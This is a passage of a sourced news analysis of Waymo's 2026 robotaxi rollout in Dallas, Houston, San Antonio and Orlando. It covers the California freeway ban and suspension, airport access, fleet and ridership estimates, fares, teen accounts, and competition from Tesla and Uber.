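Waymo has never offered public freeway rides in any of the four cities. When it opened Miami and Orlando to everyone in April, it began introducing highway trips in Miami but not in Orlando. In August it said it would soon start driving on Dallas freeways with nobody at the wheel, which it called the last step before offering those routes to the public.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing similar incidents in May. Waymo replied that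 the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

California has no authority over Waymo's cars in other states, but on the same day the company suspended public freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The suspension did not affect riders in the four newer cities that day because Waymo was not offering public freeway rides there.

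They will probably have to wait longer, though. Waymo told Kelety that it was still testing on freeways with employees behind the wheel. If it applies the same rule in Dallas, it cannot run driverless freeway tests there, whether or not it had begun them. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem, and Waymo has given no date for resuming the rides elsewhere.

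The delay also limits the benefit of enlarging a service area, because without freeways the new trips across it are the slowest ones.

### Airports

San Antonio is the only one of the four cities where the public can take a Waymo to the airport. Waymo had briefly offered airport trips to invited riders before the April flood, and it opened them to everyone in October. In Waymo's announcement, Jesus Saenz, the city's director of airports, called the opening a "significant milestone". CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides* (2026) also lists the airport among the places served.

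In Dallas, Waymo was testing driverless cars at Love Field's terminals in August and expected to carry travelers "soon", but it does not appear to have started by early December. Love Field is a few miles from downtown, so the cars can get there on ordinary streets. Dallas Fort Worth International, the region's much larger airport, is farther out, and Waymo's August announcement did not mention it.

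Orlando seems close to getting airport service. WFTV reported that by 9 November Waymo had completed its test runs to and from Orlando International and was waiting for final approval from airport officials. The airport is probably the most valuable addition Waymo could make in Orlando, since most tourists who fly in have to get from there to a hotel.

Houston is the furthest behind. Waymo did not mention airports or freeways in its August announcement for the city. George Bush Intercontinental is about 20 miles from downtown, and few people with a flight to catch would choose to travel that far on surface streets.

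### Cars and fleet size

Waymo did not specify in its opening announcements whether riders in the four cities would get the Jaguar I-PACE or the newer Ojai. Most detailed accounts of rides there describe the Jaguar. In July Waymo began driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 autonomously with a specialist present, and the forecasting company FutureSearch expected Hyundais to join the fleet in December.

The choice of vehicle matters mainly for supply, which riders will notice first in their waiting times. Waymo needs many more cars to serve four large cities properly, and the newer vehicles have the cheaper sixth-generation system.

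No public source gives a fleet size for each city. The number of Waymos registered in Texas, including those in Austin, rose by 28% between 28 May and 1 September. FutureSearch found 3,871 vehicles nationally in a June recall filing and 4,488 in the filings of 19 and 20 November, an increase of 16%. Texas so seems to have received more than its share of new cars over the summer, around the time when Dallas and Houston opened to everyone. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers.

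The figure of "about 3,000" cars remained in use after it was out of date. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) still gave it in June.

### Fares, waiting times and demand

On the day Orlando opened to everyone, WKMG reporter Alex Cook rode a Waymo from Icon Park to SeaWorld and took an Uber back. Each trip took about 20 minutes. The Waymo cost $11.80, 31% more than the Uber at $8.98, though a $2.82 tip to the Uber driver would have made the totals equal.

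One pair of trips cannot show which service is usually cheaper, especially since both companies change prices with demand. But the result is consistent with the earlier San Francisco comparison and Waymo's estimate for a typical Orlando trip.

Cook noticed a bigger difference in where the cars would stop. The Waymo app offers a set of pickup and drop-off points, marked by blue lines on the map, and a rider may have to walk to one, whereas an Uber driver can usually stop wherever the passenger is standing. The walk might be a minor nuisance in dry weather but much worse with luggage or in heavy rain. Cook's Uber driver said of Waymos, "I hate them," and explained that they are doing his job.

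Waymo has not announced an average waiting time for any of the four cities, and WKMG did not report how long Cook waited. The average wait is the most important missing figure, because a service open to everyone is not much use for getting to work if a car takes half an hour to arrive. General access could have made waits longer at first if the number of riders grew faster than the number of cars.

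The World Cup was the largest test of demand, but it came before the Texas cities had opened to everyone. By Waymo's count, Houston received over a million visitors for the tournament, and they could ride only if they or a companion had an invitation. Waymo calls itself a "premier way" for many of them to reach the stadium but doesn't give the number of trips. Dallas's matches were in Arlington, well west of the first Dallas service area, and Waymo's announcement for the city doesn't mention the tournament.

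Steadier demand may come from people who cannot drive. In Waymo's Houston announcement, Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas said that blind riders could now hail a car knowing it would accept them and their guide dogs. Human drivers sometimes illegally refuse guide dogs. In the Dallas announcement, Chris Justl of Epilepsy Foundation Texas made a similar case for people whose medical conditions limit their driving. Waymo chose these statements, but the benefit is real. A slightly higher fare may matter less to these riders.

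It is unclear whether fares cover Waymo's costs in any city. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other businesses in one division. That division had $372 million of revenue and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would have given 6.5 million rides in the quarter. If all the revenue had come from fares, the average ride would have cost $57, so the other businesses must have brought in much of the revenue. The loss cannot be divided up this way, but Waymo is a large and fast-growing part of the division.

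### Teenage accounts

On 2 December Waymo began offering accounts to people aged 13 to 17 in all four cities, as well as in Miami and Tampa. *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial report, lists all six. *San Antonio teens can now open their own Waymo accounts* (Dutta, 2026) covered the change locally. Phoenix and Nashville already had teen accounts, so the total rose to eight cities (Greenberg, 2026, *Orlando is now one of just 8 cities to launch Waymo*).

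A parent or guardian has to link the teenager's account to their own. The teenager can then hail a car anywhere in the service area and bring up to three friends of a similar age. When Waymo introduced the accounts in Nashville in September, it said parents could follow the trip and would receive receipts, and that specially trained support agents would handle teenagers' calls.

The attraction for Waymo is regular business. Teenagers go to school, practice and part-time jobs on a fixed schedule, often with a parent driving. 中财网 sees the accounts as a way to turn families into habitual customers while competitors expand, and notes that Uber already offers something similar.

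Waymo also cites a study it did with the Boys & Girls Clubs of the Valley and the Legacy Institute, in which the share of participants reporting stress fell from 86% to 43% when they could use its cars to commute to summer internships. The study is weak evidence because the announcement does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group. Still, a reliable ride plausibly makes an internship less stressful. The benefit in the four cities will depend on whether a family's home and school are both inside the service area.

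### Competitors

Tesla's robotaxis reached Orlando in July, a little later than the company had planned. WFTV's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Orlando* (2026) reported on 22 July that the service had also started in Miami, Tampa, Dallas and Houston, but did not list San Antonio. The cars rely on cameras and lack the lidar that Waymo uses, and WFTV said they had nobody behind the wheel.

Tesla was therefore in three of the four cities within five months of Waymo's launch, but it had few cars. In late May its registered fleet in Texas was less than a tenth the size of Waymo's, and in June Gil still described Tesla's fleet as very modest. For most people in Dallas or Houston that summer, the realistic alternative to a Waymo was an Uber or a Lyft with a human driver.

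Uber plans to bring its own robotaxis to Houston by mid-2027, with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. Gil reports that Houston will be the second market for the service, after the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars are Lucid Gravity SUVs with cameras, lidar, radar and Nuro's driving system. In June the partners had a test fleet of nearly 100 vehicles across California and Texas, and Uber had raised its long-term order from 20,000 cars to at least 35,000.

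Uber has also secured a 50,000-square-foot depot in Houston, with 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays. The site will have more than four megawatts of power, enough for all 40 chargers to draw about 100 kilowatts each at once. Uber plans to break ground in early 2027, only a few months before the scheduled opening. A short construction delay could easily push the launch into the second half of the year, unless the cars can start from another site.

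Uber has more reason to compete with Waymo in Houston than in Austin or Atlanta, because in Houston it loses every trip that moves to a Waymo.

### The target of one million rides a week

In February, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told Bloomberg Television that the company would pass one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). Two weeks later she called Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando "critical to our plans" (KERA News, 2026).

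In March, Waymo announced 500,000 rides a week, up from 400,000 in February and twice the weekly figure for April 2025. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* attributed some of the growth to new territory. The four new cities had only a few dozen cars each by then, so they cannot have contributed much.

Waymo has not announced a higher figure since. Alphabet gave no weekly total in its July and October results, and on 17 November a spokesperson still described the service as giving "over half a million trips each week", according to FutureSearch.

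The true number of weekly rides has probably risen. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless miles grew from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November, an increase of roughly 50%. Rides may not have grown as fast, because those miles include empty trips, tests and longer journeys. FutureSearch estimates the current total at 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. At February's average of 133 rides per car per week, a fleet of 4,488 cars would give a similar figure of just under 600,000.

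Waymo does not say how many of these rides take place in each city. If all 736 cars on the Texas register in September were in service and as busy as the February average, they would have given about 98,000 rides a week. Dallas, Houston and San Antonio would have provided only part of that total, because it includes Austin and San Antonio was still closed to the public for most of the month.

FutureSearch considers it highly improbable that Waymo will reach one million rides a week by the end of the year. With Waymo's November fleet, each car would have to average about 32 rides a day, compared with 19 in February. The freeway suspension and the storm closures in San Francisco made that harder. Starting from 600,000 weekly rides in early December, Waymo would have to add 400,000 in less than four weeks, as many as it was providing in total when it opened the four cities.
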